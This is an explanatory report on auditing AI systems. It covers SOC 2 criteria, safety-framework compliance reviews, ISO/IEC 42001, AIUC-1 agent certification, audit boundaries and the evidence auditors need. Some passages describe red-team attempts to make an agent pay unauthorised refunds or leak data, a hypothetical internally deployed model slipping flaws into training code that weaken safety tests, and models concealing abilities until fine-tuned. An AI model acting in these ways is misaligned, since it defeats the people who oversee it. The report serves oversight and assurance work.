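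A buyer still could not infer from a clean opinion that the vendor had controls for all seven subjects, and would have to look for them in the system description and the auditor's tests. On Umesh's account, the draft's AI subjects also include no minimum level of accuracy. They do not name fairness either, although the point on automated decisions might cover it. KPMG does list bias and explainability among the AI risks that companies may have to monitor. Tolliver could adopt the 2027 criteria early, document its thinking on every AI point, and still receive an unqualified opinion in a year with 28,800 wrong decisions.

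A company that wants an auditor to test AI topics as requirements has to add criteria from outside the trust services criteria. Schellman offers a "SOC 2+" report that adds the 38 controls in an annex to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The AICPA has also looked beyond SOC 2, joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in October 2026 in offering a certification for AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

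## Standards written for AI and what makes a criterion testable

An auditor who takes AI criteria from outside the trust services criteria first has to decide whether anyone could audit against them. US attestation standards contain a test for this. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, which preserves an older AICPA text, an accountant may accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable and the report's users have access to them. Suitable criteria have four attributes:

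- Relevance: they bear on the subject.
- Objectivity: they are free from bias.
- Measurability: they permit reasonably consistent measurements, in numbers or in words.
- Completeness: they omit no relevant factor that would change the conclusion.

Current AICPA standards list the same four attributes, according to CGMA, a publication for management accountants. The IAASB lists five, according to ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. Reliability corresponds roughly to measurability and neutrality to objectivity, so understandability is the main addition.

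Measurability is the hardest requirement to meet for AI. Under the PCAOB text, competent people who use the same criterion should ordinarily get materially similar results, and an accountant should refuse the work if the criteria are too vague or subjective for that. The results need not be identical, and they may vary more for forecasts than for the past returns of an investment portfolio.

Two companies may also choose different suitable criteria for the same subject. In the text's example, one company measures customer satisfaction by whether it resolved every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, and another counts repeat purchases within three months. A company whose customers have no other supplier might do well on repeat purchases and badly on complaints. The client or the responsible party selects the criterion, so a reader should ask why it chose that one.

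The accountant's duty to check criteria depends on who wrote them. Criteria are suitable by definition if a body designated by the AICPA's governing council issued them, and ordinarily suitable if expert groups developed them through due process, including public comment. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is following such a process for its draft revision of the trust services criteria. Criteria written by a company, or by an industry group without due process, are not presumed suitable, so the accountant has to test them against the four attributes.

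### Three claims about a model

Suppose a frontier developer asks an accountant to examine the claim "our model is safe". The claim is relevant, since it is what the public wants to know. But one expert may take it to mean that the model refuses to help build weapons, and another that it never encourages a suicidal user. Even experts who agreed on the meaning could disagree about how much risk is tolerable. The claim is also incomplete, because it lists no factors and nobody can tell which are missing. The accountant should decline, and the developer then has to say what it means by "safe", which will make the claim narrower.

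One candidate is the claim "we followed our published safety framework". In a safety framework, a developer describes the dangerous capabilities it will watch for and the precautions it will take if they appear. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They propose that outsiders review whether developers keep these promises, and two companies, Anthropic and Abu Dhabi's G42, had already committed to commissioning such reviews. They call this a compliance review, as distinct from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks.

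The new claim is much easier to measure. If the developer promised to run certain tests before every release, an auditor can compare the test dates with the release dates. But the claim is less relevant to the public's question, because a developer can comply with a weak framework. Its objectivity is also doubtful, since the developer wrote the rules and can rewrite them. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework, from 2023, as "speculative" and subject to refinement. An auditor would at least have to record which version applied on each date, or a developer could relax a threshold shortly before crossing it and still comply.

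Some commitments are worded so that a developer cannot break them. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic complies with this whether or not it consults anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest that developers replace such clauses with if-then commitments that state what would trigger a consultation, and that reviewers list the commitments that need a more precise definition. Such a list might be as useful to outsiders as the review's overall result.

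A third claim is that "the model gave dangerous help in no more than 1% of attempts on a fixed set of 2,000 prompts". This is the most measurable of the three, because two competent testers who used the same prompts, settings and scoring guide should get similar results. It is also the least complete, because the prompts cover only the attacks that their writers thought of, and the percentage does not reflect how bad the failures were. A model could pass with 20 dangerous answers, whether they explained how to pick a lock or how to culture a pathogen.

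Averages can hide other problems. Suppose Tolliver, the invented company with the refund agent, sets a threshold of 97% accuracy. One request in ten comes from a shopper who writes poor English, and the agent gets 20% of those wrong but only 1% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 97.1%, so it passes, although it is wrong 20 times as often for these shoppers as for others. A separate threshold for each group would solve this if someone thought to set one.

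A numeric criterion can look more objective than it is, because someone chose the 1% and the 2,000 prompts. A developer that has already seen the results can set a threshold it knows the system will meet, so the auditor should check when the developer set the threshold.

Numerical tests also conflict with the rule that users must have access to the criteria. If the developer publishes the prompts, it or anyone else can train a model to pass them. A workable compromise might be to publish the threshold, the method and the scoring guide but keep the prompts secret, though readers would then have to trust the auditor's judgment of them. The PCAOB text lets an accountant use criteria that only specified parties can see, if the report goes only to those parties. That would work better for a report to a government agency than for one to the public.

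### Turning a law or a promise into criteria

Most laws and safety frameworks are too general to audit directly, so someone has to translate them into conditions an auditor can check. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) calls an audit against such conditions a "criterion audit". The auditor must be able to verify each condition from evidence obtainable during the audit and reach an unambiguous opinion on it. The system complies only if it meets every condition. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues work for BABL AI, which has used this method for paid audits since 2022, so they know its practical problems but also gain if its use spreads.

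Lam and colleagues use a New York City law on bias in hiring software as their worked example. The law requires an independent audit that includes impact ratios, which compare the rates at which the software selects different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Lam and colleagues derived 14 criteria from the law and their own experience. Eight concern the calculation, three governance and three risk assessment. The governance criteria require, for example, that the company have a party who is accountable for bias risks and has influence over changes to the product.

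The law does not require the governance and risk criteria. Lam and colleagues added them because a company can do the arithmetic correctly and still measure the wrong thing. They describe a tool that lists job candidates over several pages, with those on the first page much more likely to get an interview. A ratio based on candidates' scores might look fair even if one group repeatedly appeared on page two. An auditor who had read a good risk assessment would know to check whether the metric accounted for page position.

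None of the eight calculation criteria sets a minimum ratio, because the law does not set one. The company has to define its data, justify what it counts as a favourable outcome, and disclose the ratios. A tool with a ratio of 0.4 could apparently meet all 14 criteria if the company calculated and disclosed the figure properly. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the underlying rule and that this law does not require a tool to pass anything.

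Homewood and colleagues describe three review methods for safety frameworks. One is to grade each commitment as the developer wrote it. This takes little effort, and readers can compare the grades with the public document, but two reviewers might grade a commitment differently if it is as loosely worded as seeking feedback on a report about the model's capabilities.

The second method translates each commitment into an objective and then into controls. One of their examples concerns a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The objective is that the safety case stays accurate after release, and the company supports it with five controls:

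- two named employees monitor the safety case
- on-call engineers have a protocol for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback
- staff review the threats every quarter
- the team meets to check the safety case after each release

A reviewer can answer yes or no to each of these, which makes the commitment far more measurable. But a company could do all five and still have an inaccurate safety case, for instance if neither monitor had the expertise to notice the error.

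The third method grades the maturity of a process on five levels. Homewood and colleagues apply it to a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At level 1, the company does little or no forecasting. At level 3, which is often the target, it has fully described its forecasting process, follows it consistently and uses the results in management decisions. It doesn't have to define measures of forecast accuracy until level 4, and its forecasts don't have to match those of top forecasters until level 5. A company could therefore reach level 3 with forecasts that are consistently wrong.

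Homewood and colleagues suggest grading the framework as written for a minimal review and using controls for more ambitious ones. None of their three packages includes maturity grading. Controls seem the right choice because a reviewer can test them and a reader can judge whether they are enough. But the company, or a firm it hires, would normally write them, and the statement "the developer complied with its safety framework" does not show how leniently the framework was translated into controls. A developer that wants the public to rely on the result should publish the controls with it.

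### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. It requires organisations to assess the potential consequences of their AI systems for individuals, groups and societies, both at planned intervals and when they propose significant changes. These assessments cover people whom the trust services criteria largely leave out, such as the victims of a fraudster who uses a company's model. The standard does not specify how much harm is acceptable, but an auditor can ask for the assessments, compare their dates with those of major releases, and check whether management changed anything as a result.

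Certification bodies carry out the audits. According to *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, a summary by the standards retailer iTeh, ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements for these bodies to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for organisations that certify management systems. It is meant to make certification bodies more competent and consistent. It came out two years after ISO/IEC 42001, so the bodies that issued the earliest certificates did not have it. Schellman was the first certification body that ANAB, a US accreditation body, accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

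The certification cycle lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits, according to Limebear's article for the voice AI company ElevenLabs, *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. A certificate is good evidence that an organisation has a working system for managing AI, but weak evidence about any particular product, because the organisation sets its own performance targets. Tolliver could hold a certificate, record its 6% error rate in an impact assessment and decide to accept that rate. A customer who sees only the certificate also learns less than a reader of a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which includes the tests and exceptions. The certificate does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act, for which European bodies are writing separate harmonised standards.

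### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a catalogue of AI controls called the AI Controls Matrix. Through its STAR for AI programme, an auditor can add these controls to a SOC 2 report as extra criteria. A company that fails to meet an added criterion risks a qualified opinion, whereas the AI subjects in the AICPA's own draft are only points of focus.

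Control A&A-02, for example, requires independent audits and assurance assessments at least once a year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, which cover companies that use other companies' AI, also require the auditor to check whether staff track audit findings until they are fixed. An auditor could verify this fairly easily from reports and dated correspondence. The control is somewhat circular, since a company might satisfy it by commissioning the same audit that tests it.

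The alliance has written separate guidelines for companies in other roles. For a company like Tolliver, which builds a product on a rented model, the *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* direct the auditor to look for records of independent specialists testing the product by attacking it. Control A&A-03 calls for audits when risks or systems change significantly, so a company that replaced its model in March might not be able to wait until December for its next audit. For the company that trained the model, the *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* direct the auditor to dataset contracts and to safeguards such as tracking whether people consented to the use of their data. Separate guidelines help because Tolliver cannot produce evidence about training data it has never seen.

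When an accountant adds the matrix to a SOC 2 examination, the work follows the usual schedule, normally once a year. A favourable Type 2 opinion then means that the added controls operated during the period. It means that the product withstood specialists' attacks only if the criteria or the company's commitments set a standard for the results of those attacks.

### AIUC-1 and the agent

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched in 2025. It covers a particular agent together with its prompts, tools and permissions. In July 2026, AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The company argues there that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a configured agent is under control. The argument is sound,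 because Tolliver could connect even an excellent model from its supplier to the wrong bank account.

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements and 130 controls, and half of the controls are optional, depending on what the agent does, according to Limebear. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the steps. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the company close them, and then attacks the live system to try to extract data, provoke harmful outputs or trigger unsafe actions. An outside auditor then examines the evidence. Schellman was the first firm to do these audits. The British standards company BSI also does them, and examines policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate, which lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor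 returns after a year.

Quarterly testing is the main advance over the other two standards. Companies can change an agent's model or prompt in an afternoon, so an annual audit may miss several versions. AIUC can also update AIUC-1 every quarter to keep up with new attacks. These updates make the tests more relevant but certificates from different months harder to compare, so a buyer needs to know which edition applied.

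One requirement concerns tool calls, the instructions an agent uses to operate other software. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, companies must have outside experts test at least every three months whether the agent can take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its intended scope. AIUC illustrates this with a refund agent. If Tolliver applied, the auditor would inspect the settings that control which payment tools the agent may use, its transaction limits and its log of tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent pay an unauthorised refund. Tolliver could leave out human approval of sensitive actions, which is a supplementary control.

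These tests would probably reveal a way around the $200 limit, but they might not catch the agent's 28,800 wrong decisions, all of which it was authorised to make.

Another requirement, D002, covers hallucinations, in which a model presents invented information as fact. According to *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, myctrl.tools' copy of the requirement, third parties must test for them at least every three months, and the company must keep a report of the risks tested, the method, the findings and the fixes. The requirement sets no maximum rate, so a buyer has to read the report to learn how often the agent hallucinated, and should ask for the failure rate as well as the number of tests. For example, Limebear writes that ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but those figures don't show how many tests the agents failed.

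Buyers should also check which optional parts a vendor selected. AIUC lists two human-oversight requirements as optional, detecting and reviewing high-risk outputs and providing mechanisms to intervene, so a certificate alone does not guarantee that anyone tested whether people can stop an agent. In an independent assessment, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser adds that documents alone can satisfy some controls on safety and harm to society, and that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", which leaves the vendor to decide what to certify. AIUC has since proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board.

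Adoption has been fairly quick. KPMG has had one of its own agents certified, and names the coding company Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey among other holders. Companies that build agents on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met, according to Limebear, and the Italian property site Immobiliare.it needed less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. It is sensible to reuse a platform's controls rather than audit them again for each customer. But most of the assurance then comes from the platform, so the buyer should look closely at the tests of what the platform's customer added.

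### Insurance and the joint offering with the AICPA

AIUC also sells insurance against losses from AI agents, and certification makes an agent eligible for it. ElevenLabs' certificate made coverage available for the agents its customers deploy. Zeltser considers this arrangement the most important issue with AIUC-1, because the same company writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the policies. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that a lenient certifier would lose money if it also had to pay for the failures of certified agents.

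The founders' argument holds for losses that the insurance covers. If an agent leaks a customer database, AIUC may face a large claim, so it has a strong reason to test for leaks. But a shopper wrongly denied a $45 refund will rarely cause a claim, and neither will a job applicant who never learns why a program rejected them. Insurance gives AIUC much less reason to look for such harms. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". It also acknowledges that certification does not guarantee safety.

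On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), The Professions Cloud's guide for accountants, describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. The two complement each other well. In Tolliver's case, SOC 2 would cover whether former employees lose their access and whether someone approves each new prompt, and AIUC-1 would cover whether an attacker can talk the agent into making an unauthorised payment.

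Bramwell reports that the partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. "Comprehensive" seems too strong, because neither half of the offering automatically requires the agent to make correct refund decisions. AIUC-1 does provide for external tests of risks that customers define, and this may be the best place for a shop to ask for an accuracy test.

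An accountant signs the SOC 2 opinion under professional standards, while AIUC issues the AIUC-1 certificate on its own authority. The partnership does not by itself make AIUC-1's requirements suitable criteria by definition, so an accountant giving an attestation opinion on them might still have to apply the four-part test.

### Process criteria and outcome criteria

Most of the requirements above are process criteria, which require a company to do something, such as test, review or approve. Outcome criteria require a result. The table gives invented examples of both and shows how a company could meet each one while things go badly.

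| Subject | Process criterion | How it could fail | Outcome criterion | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | A second employee approves the test results before each release | The employee approves a version that is wrong 6% of the time | At least 97% of decisions match the shop's policy | The errors fall mostly on one group of shoppers |
| Hiring software | The company calculates and discloses impact ratios | The ratio for women is 0.4 | Every group's ratio is at least 0.8 | Recruiters read only the first page of candidates |
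| Capability forecasts | Staff make a new forecast every quarter | The forecasts are always too late | Forecasts beat a stated accuracy score | Staff choose easy questions |
| Model weights | Two people approve every export | Both approve without looking | Hired attackers fail to copy the weights in two weeks | A real attacker spends a year |

The best argument for process criteria is that some outcomes are too rare or too terrible to wait for. A developer that has never had its model weights stolen may have excellent security or just good luck, and an auditor who looks only at the number of thefts can't tell which. Procedures can be in place before the first theft. Process criteria also suit risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. A duty to review threats every quarter may still be useful after last year's threshold has become irrelevant. Companies control their procedures more directly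 than their results, so they are easier to hold responsible for skipping one. Lam and colleagues add that a measurement is only as reliable as the organisation that produced it.

Outcome criteria measure what people care about. A shopper cares about getting the right refund, not how many employees approved the prompt. They also leave companies free to find cheaper or better methods, and let buyers compare vendors. A company with a large compliance department can produce impressive records of almost any process, but it is harder to achieve a low error rate without making fewer errors.

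Lam and colleagues see no immediate cause for concern but note that companies could reverse-engineer their criteria to game an audit. An outcome threshold would give such companies a precise target. Experts may also disagree about which measure to use. They have proposed several mathematical definitions of fairness, and a hiring tool can satisfy one and violate another, so the choice of definition may determine whether the tool passes.

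Whether to audit outcomes or procedures should depend mainly on how often the outcome occurs and whether people can score it consistently. Tolliver's refund decisions are frequent and easy to score, so auditors have little excuse for checking only the procedures around them. For the theft of model weights or the misuse of a model to build a weapon, auditors have to rely mostly on procedures, along with substitute outcomes such as the result of a staged attack.

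For many systems, a good criterion would combine the two. A shop could ask Tolliver to promise that at least 97% of decisions will match its policy in every language group, that two employees will independently re-decide a random sample each month, and that Tolliver will pause automatic refunds if accuracy falls below 97% two months in a row. An auditor could test all three promises, and holding meetings would not be enough to meet them.

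## Where the boundary of an AI audit is drawn

Even a well-written criterion applies only to the system the auditor examines, and in a SOC 2 examination the audited company proposes the boundary of that system. This is reasonable because the company knows its own technology best and an audit without limits would never finish. But the company also has an incentive to include only the parts it runs well. If Tolliver sold a second AI product that scores shoppers for fraud and left it out of the examination, the report on its refund agent could be completely accurate and still omit the product most likely to hurt somebody.

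### The system description

The boundary appears in management's description of the system, which must follow nine AICPA criteria. Among other things, the company must describe its services, system components, subcontractors and, in a Type 2 report, significant changes during the period. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) highlights two criteria that were new in that version, one on the company's principal commitments and one on system incidents.

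A reader can check the boundary against the commitments. If Tolliver lists the $200 approval rule as a commitment, its payment software has to be inside the boundary, because nobody could judge whether the commitment was met without examining that software. The incident criterion is less helpful because it covers only incidents that resulted from failed controls or caused a significant failure to meet commitments, so Tolliver need not mention wrong refunds that broke no commitment.

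Management is responsible for the description, but the audit firm Linford & Co writes that the auditor often drafts it for the company to review. This probably makes descriptions clearer, but the auditor then gives an opinion on a text it wrote largely from what the company said.

The auditor can still test the boundary by comparing the description with contracts, invoices and diagrams of where data goes. If Tolliver pays a model developer and its description mentions no language model, the auditor should object, because readers would misunderstand how the service works. But the auditor cannot normally make Tolliver add the fraud product. EY suggests that companies define AI and inventory their AI as part of identifying system boundaries. An auditor with that inventory could at least ask about every item missing from the description.

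Published practice is looser than this. The *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 Type 2 Report* by the audit firm Sensiba covers Exa, an AI search company whose products include a tool that carries out multi-step research on its own. Exa's lists of infrastructure and software include Amazon's servers, a password manager and personnel software, but no AI model. Exa may run its own models on those servers, but a buyer could not learn from the lists which model handles the buyer's queries. Sensiba concluded that Exa's description of its system met the AICPA's criteria, but warned that the description might omit things an individual reader considers important.

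### Carve-outs and assumed controls

Most software companies depend on subcontractors. The AICPA calls a subcontractor a subservice organisation if the company needs the subcontractor's controls, along with its own, to keep its commitments. Management may treat a subservice organisation in one of two ways, according to Blanco and Best's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to their written statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans.

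Under the inclusive method, the description covers the subcontractor's relevant systems and controls, and the auditor tests them. The subcontractor's management has to cooperate and sign its own assertion. A cloud host with many customers has little reason to do this for each one.

Under the carve-out method, which is far more common, management describes what the subcontractor does and states which types of controls it assumes the subcontractor operates. The auditor tests how the company monitors the subcontractor but does not test the subcontractor's controls. Management also lists the controls it assumes its customers operate, such as removing their former employees' access to the service.

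Sensiba concluded that Exa's controls were effective if its subcontractors and customers also operated the controls that Exa had assumed, but it did not evaluate either group's controls. Exa's management says its description does not disclose the subcontractors' actual controls. So if a subcontractor's control failed, Sensiba's opinion would still be correct, but a customer could no longer rely on that opinion to conclude that Exa had kept its commitments.

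This arrangement works well for physical security. Exa relies on Amazon to guard the data centres, and it would be wasteful for the auditors of thousands of software companies to inspect them separately. Physical security is also familiar, the division of work is clear, and a customer can look for a report on the host. These reasons apply less to a language model's judgment.

Tolliver can also influence whether its model developer counts as a subservice organisation. It could argue that its payment limit and other controls are enough to meet its security commitments whatever the model does. If the auditor agreed, the developer would be an ordinary supplier, and Tolliver would not have to list any assumptions about it.

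### A bad model update and three clean reports

Suppose the developer does count, and that Tolliver, the developer and the developer's cloud host each have a favourable SOC 2 Type 2 report on security for the same calendar year. On 1 March the developer updates its model without changing the model's name. The new version gives in more easily to insistent customers, and the refund agent's error rate rises from 6% to 10%. The agent handles 40,000 requests a month, so it makes 1,600 extra mistakes each month. The increase is spread evenly over 300 shops and triggers no alert. Tolliver notices at the end of May, after 4,800 extra mistakes.

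| Whose report | What the auditor examined | What the auditor found about the update | Whom the company relies on to catch the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolliver | Prompts, permissions, payment software | Tolliver changed nothing on 1 March, so there was no approval to test | The developer, which should test updates before release |
| Model developer | Security of the model service | Staff authorised, tested and approved the update | Tolliver, which should check that the model suits its use |
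| Cloud host | Buildings, machines and the software that separates customers | The machines ran normally | The developer, which answers for what it runs on them |

The developer's report comes closest to covering the update, because the developer made it. But the developer's auditor checked whether staff followed the release process, and the developer had never promised anything about refunds. Tolliver and the developer each assumed the other would catch the problem. Tolliver may also have listed weekly refund reviews by the shops as a customer control, which would make the shops responsible for catching it.

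The criterion on significant changes partly remedies this. Once Tolliver knows about the update, its auditor could insist that the description mention it, so the shops would at least learn that it happened.

The inclusive method would not have solved the problem, because widening the boundary gives the auditor more to test but does not add a criterion. Tolliver's auditor would have visited the developer, found the same approvals and recorded no exception, since no commitment covered accuracy.

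A buyer can find the gap by comparing the reports. The buyer checks whether the developer's auditor tested each control that Tolliver assumes the developer has, and whether Tolliver's auditor tested each control that the developer assumes Tolliver has. To close the gap, the developer could formally commit to giving advance notice of model changes, and Tolliver could formally commit to sending its test requests. Each auditor would then test its own client's commitment.

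The dates have to match too. Sensiba's report on Exa, for example, covers only three months, from 19 June to 18 September 2025.

SOC for Cybersecurity, an accountants' examination of an organisation's cybersecurity risk management programme, has no carve-out. Blanco and Best note that management is responsible for every control in the programme, including those a third party performs, and must address them all in its description. A similar rule for AI would stop Tolliver from leaving the model's behaviour to its supplier, but it would also require Tolliver to describe controls that a much larger company may refuse to explain.

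### The November 2026 proposal

The current description criteria date from 2018, before companies began building products on rented language models. According to Hicks and Dettloff in *Impact of AICPA SOC 2 updates*, the AICPA issued new guidance in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged. On 17 November 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, it asked for comments on a proposed update to the criteria. This proposal is separate from the October draft of the trust services criteria.

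For buyers of AI products, the description criteria may matter as much as the October draft, because they determine what a reader learns about the model and its supplier. KPMG expects the use of AI by companies and their vendors to affect system descriptions. A useful revision would require a company to name each model its service depends on, list the versions it used during the period, and state who can change them and with how much notice. In the example above, Tolliver would then have had to find out about the 1 March update to write its description. The shops already know that the service uses AI, so a requirement to disclose only that would do little for them.

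### A product, a model or a whole developer

An auditor of AI can take a deployed product, a model or an entire developer as the subject.

The product is the natural audit boundary for most buyers. It includes the model and the prompt, tools and permissions around it, so an auditor can measure, for example, whether refunds follow a shop's policy. AIUC-1 takes this approach, and the AICPA's joint offering with AIUC may extend it. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the offering is being piloted, and a full launch is expected in early 2027. The drawback is that there are a great many products, and each changes often.

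An audit of the model could serve every company that builds on it. It is well suited to testing the model's capabilities, such as whether it can find exploitable flaws in software, but much less informative about how the model behaves in a particular product. A model that refuses a request in a chat window may carry it out when another company gives it a different prompt and a set of tools.

An audit of the developer covers the organisation that trains, protects and releases the models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that audits of the most advanced developers need this breadth because risk arises from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance. They call drawing a conclusion about the whole from one component an "abstraction error". They want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social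 effects such as addiction to AI. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

Internal deployment is the clearest case for auditing more than released products. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the developer never deploys it externally. For example, a developer might use an unreleased model for months to write training code. If the model introduced a flaw that weakened the safety tests, every later model could be affected, and an audit that began with a released product would start too late.

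An audit of a chatbot's safeguards does not cover theft of the model's weights, so the auditor also has to examine how the developer secures the weights, including copies that no customer uses.

Safety decisions are even harder to see from outside. Two developers could publish the same test results for similar models even if an executive at one of them had overruled the safety team and released the model early. To discover this, an auditor would need internal messages, meeting minutes and interviews with the people who objected.

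Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to have a say in the boundary, adjusting the scope as problems emerge. Auditors would compare a developer's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as the developer's own policies, so a developer could not shrink its audit by promising less, as Tolliver can in a SOC 2 examination. This seems to be the proposal's strongest feature, but it depends on best practices specific enough for two auditors to apply in the same way, and few exist yet for subjects such as internal deployment.

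Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and might benefit from broader audits. This is a reason to check their argument carefully, but the examples above do not depend on who presents them.

### The objections to a broad audit

A broader audit requires more money and attention. An audit team with 2,000 hours can spend them all on one product or spend 100 on each of 20 subjects, and 100 hours may not be enough to understand how a developer secures its weights. The developer's engineers also have to spend time answering questions. A broad but shallow audit could be worse than a narrow one if readers assumed that the auditor had examined everything closely.

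Cost is a weaker objection for these companies. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art, and few developers can build such systems without very large budgets. The shortage of qualified people is a more serious objection. The paper suggests that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors for expertise they lack, examine slow-moving subjects such as governance periodically, and use automated monitoring for subjects that change daily.

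The paper also allows an audit to concentrate on one area, provided that other audits together cover the rest. This is sensible, but it could recreate the problem in Tolliver's supply chain. A security auditor and a model tester might each assume that the other had examined internal deployment. Somebody would need to keep a list of the areas and check that each one had an auditor.

An audit of "the whole developer" also needs a defined boundary. A developer may train models on another company's computers, hire contractors to label data and put a research team in a subsidiary. The auditor would have to decide which of these to include, and the developer would have its own preferences.

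Confidentiality is the other main objection. An auditor who examines training methods, security weaknesses and internal disputes learns what rivals and hostile governments would most like to know. The auditor's computers become a target, and a detailed report on weak defences would help an intruder. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

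That reply is persuasive for minutes, policies and access logs, which auditors in other industries read every day. It is less persuasive for training methods, because an expert may remember a valuable idea after handing back the document. Some developers might reasonably withhold a few technical details from everyone outside the company, as long as the auditor reports the omission and explains how it affects the conclusion.

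The paper would also let developers and auditors publish shortened or redacted reports, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full text. Redaction could bring back the original problem, because a developer that no longer controlled the audit's scope might regain some control by deciding what the public sees. The auditor should therefore have to approve the public version and list the subjects removed from it, so that readers don't mistake a missing result on internal deployment for a clean one.

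## What evidence and access an AI auditor needs

Even an auditor who may examine a whole developer depends on that developer for almost all the evidence, from the model to the minutes of the meeting that approved its release. An accountant who doubts a company's cash balance can write to its bank, but an AI auditor has few such outside sources. A cloud provider could confirm how many chips a developer rented, but not what the developer did with them. The terms of access therefore largely determine which conclusions an auditor can justify.

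### What each kind of evidence can support

Suppose a developer claims that it tested a new model before release and that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. An auditor needs more than one kind of evidence to find out whether the tests took place, whether customers are using the tested version, and what the model can do.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
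|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The developer promised to test and published a result | The conditions of the test, and any results the developer left out |
| Interviews | Who objected to the release, and why managers went ahead | Whether people remember correctly and feel free to speak |
| Queries to the model | The model can do something, because it just did | Whether it could do more with a better prompt or better tools |
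| Internal records | The tests took place on a certain date, and a named person approved the release | Whether the records cover every test and every model |
| Logs | Which version customers used, and how much computing power each project took | Whether anyone edited the logs or switched them off |
| Model weights | Whether the model has abilities that it does not show when asked | What the developer intended, and which other models it has |
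| Training data | Whether the model had already seen the test questions | How the model behaves in use |

Queries are much better at refuting the developer's claim than at confirming it. A single working attack disproves it. If 2,000 independent attempts all fail, the auditor can be about 95% confident that attempts of the same kind succeed less than 0.15% of the time (roughly three divided by the number of attempts). This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of attempts, which criminals are free to make.

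An auditor with access to the model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of the task being tested. If a model that failed every hacking test starts to pass after an afternoon of fine-tuning, its earlier failures were poor evidence that it was harmless. This matters most if someone might steal the weights, because the thief could fine-tune the model too.

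Logs of chip use are the best evidence about models that the developer has not mentioned. For example, a developer might run 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and have logs that assign 7.5 million of those to named projects. If its last large model took 1.2 million chip-days to train, the missing 1.5 million would be enough to train another one in secret. Idle chips and repairs may explain the whole gap, so the auditor would also need records of those. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of check compute accounting. They consider it technically difficult and expect auditors in less demanding engagements to accept the developer's figures without verifying them.

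### The argument over query access

Much of the debate about access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). An auditor with black-box access can send prompts to a model but sees only its responses, while white-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal calculations. The paper argues that white-box access permits stronger attacks. The auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model furthest towards a harmful answer, instead of having to guess.

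Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, their term for access to code, documentation, data and internal test results. This material helps auditors decide where to look. They conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, because finding no problems after a week of queries is much weaker evidence than finding none with access to the weights.

Later in 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argued that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Auditors can query any model, whatever its design, and the answers reflect how the system would behave in practice. They can also test situations that have not yet arisen, which they cannot do with past records. Black-box access is also less risky for the developer, because nothing valuable leaves its computers.

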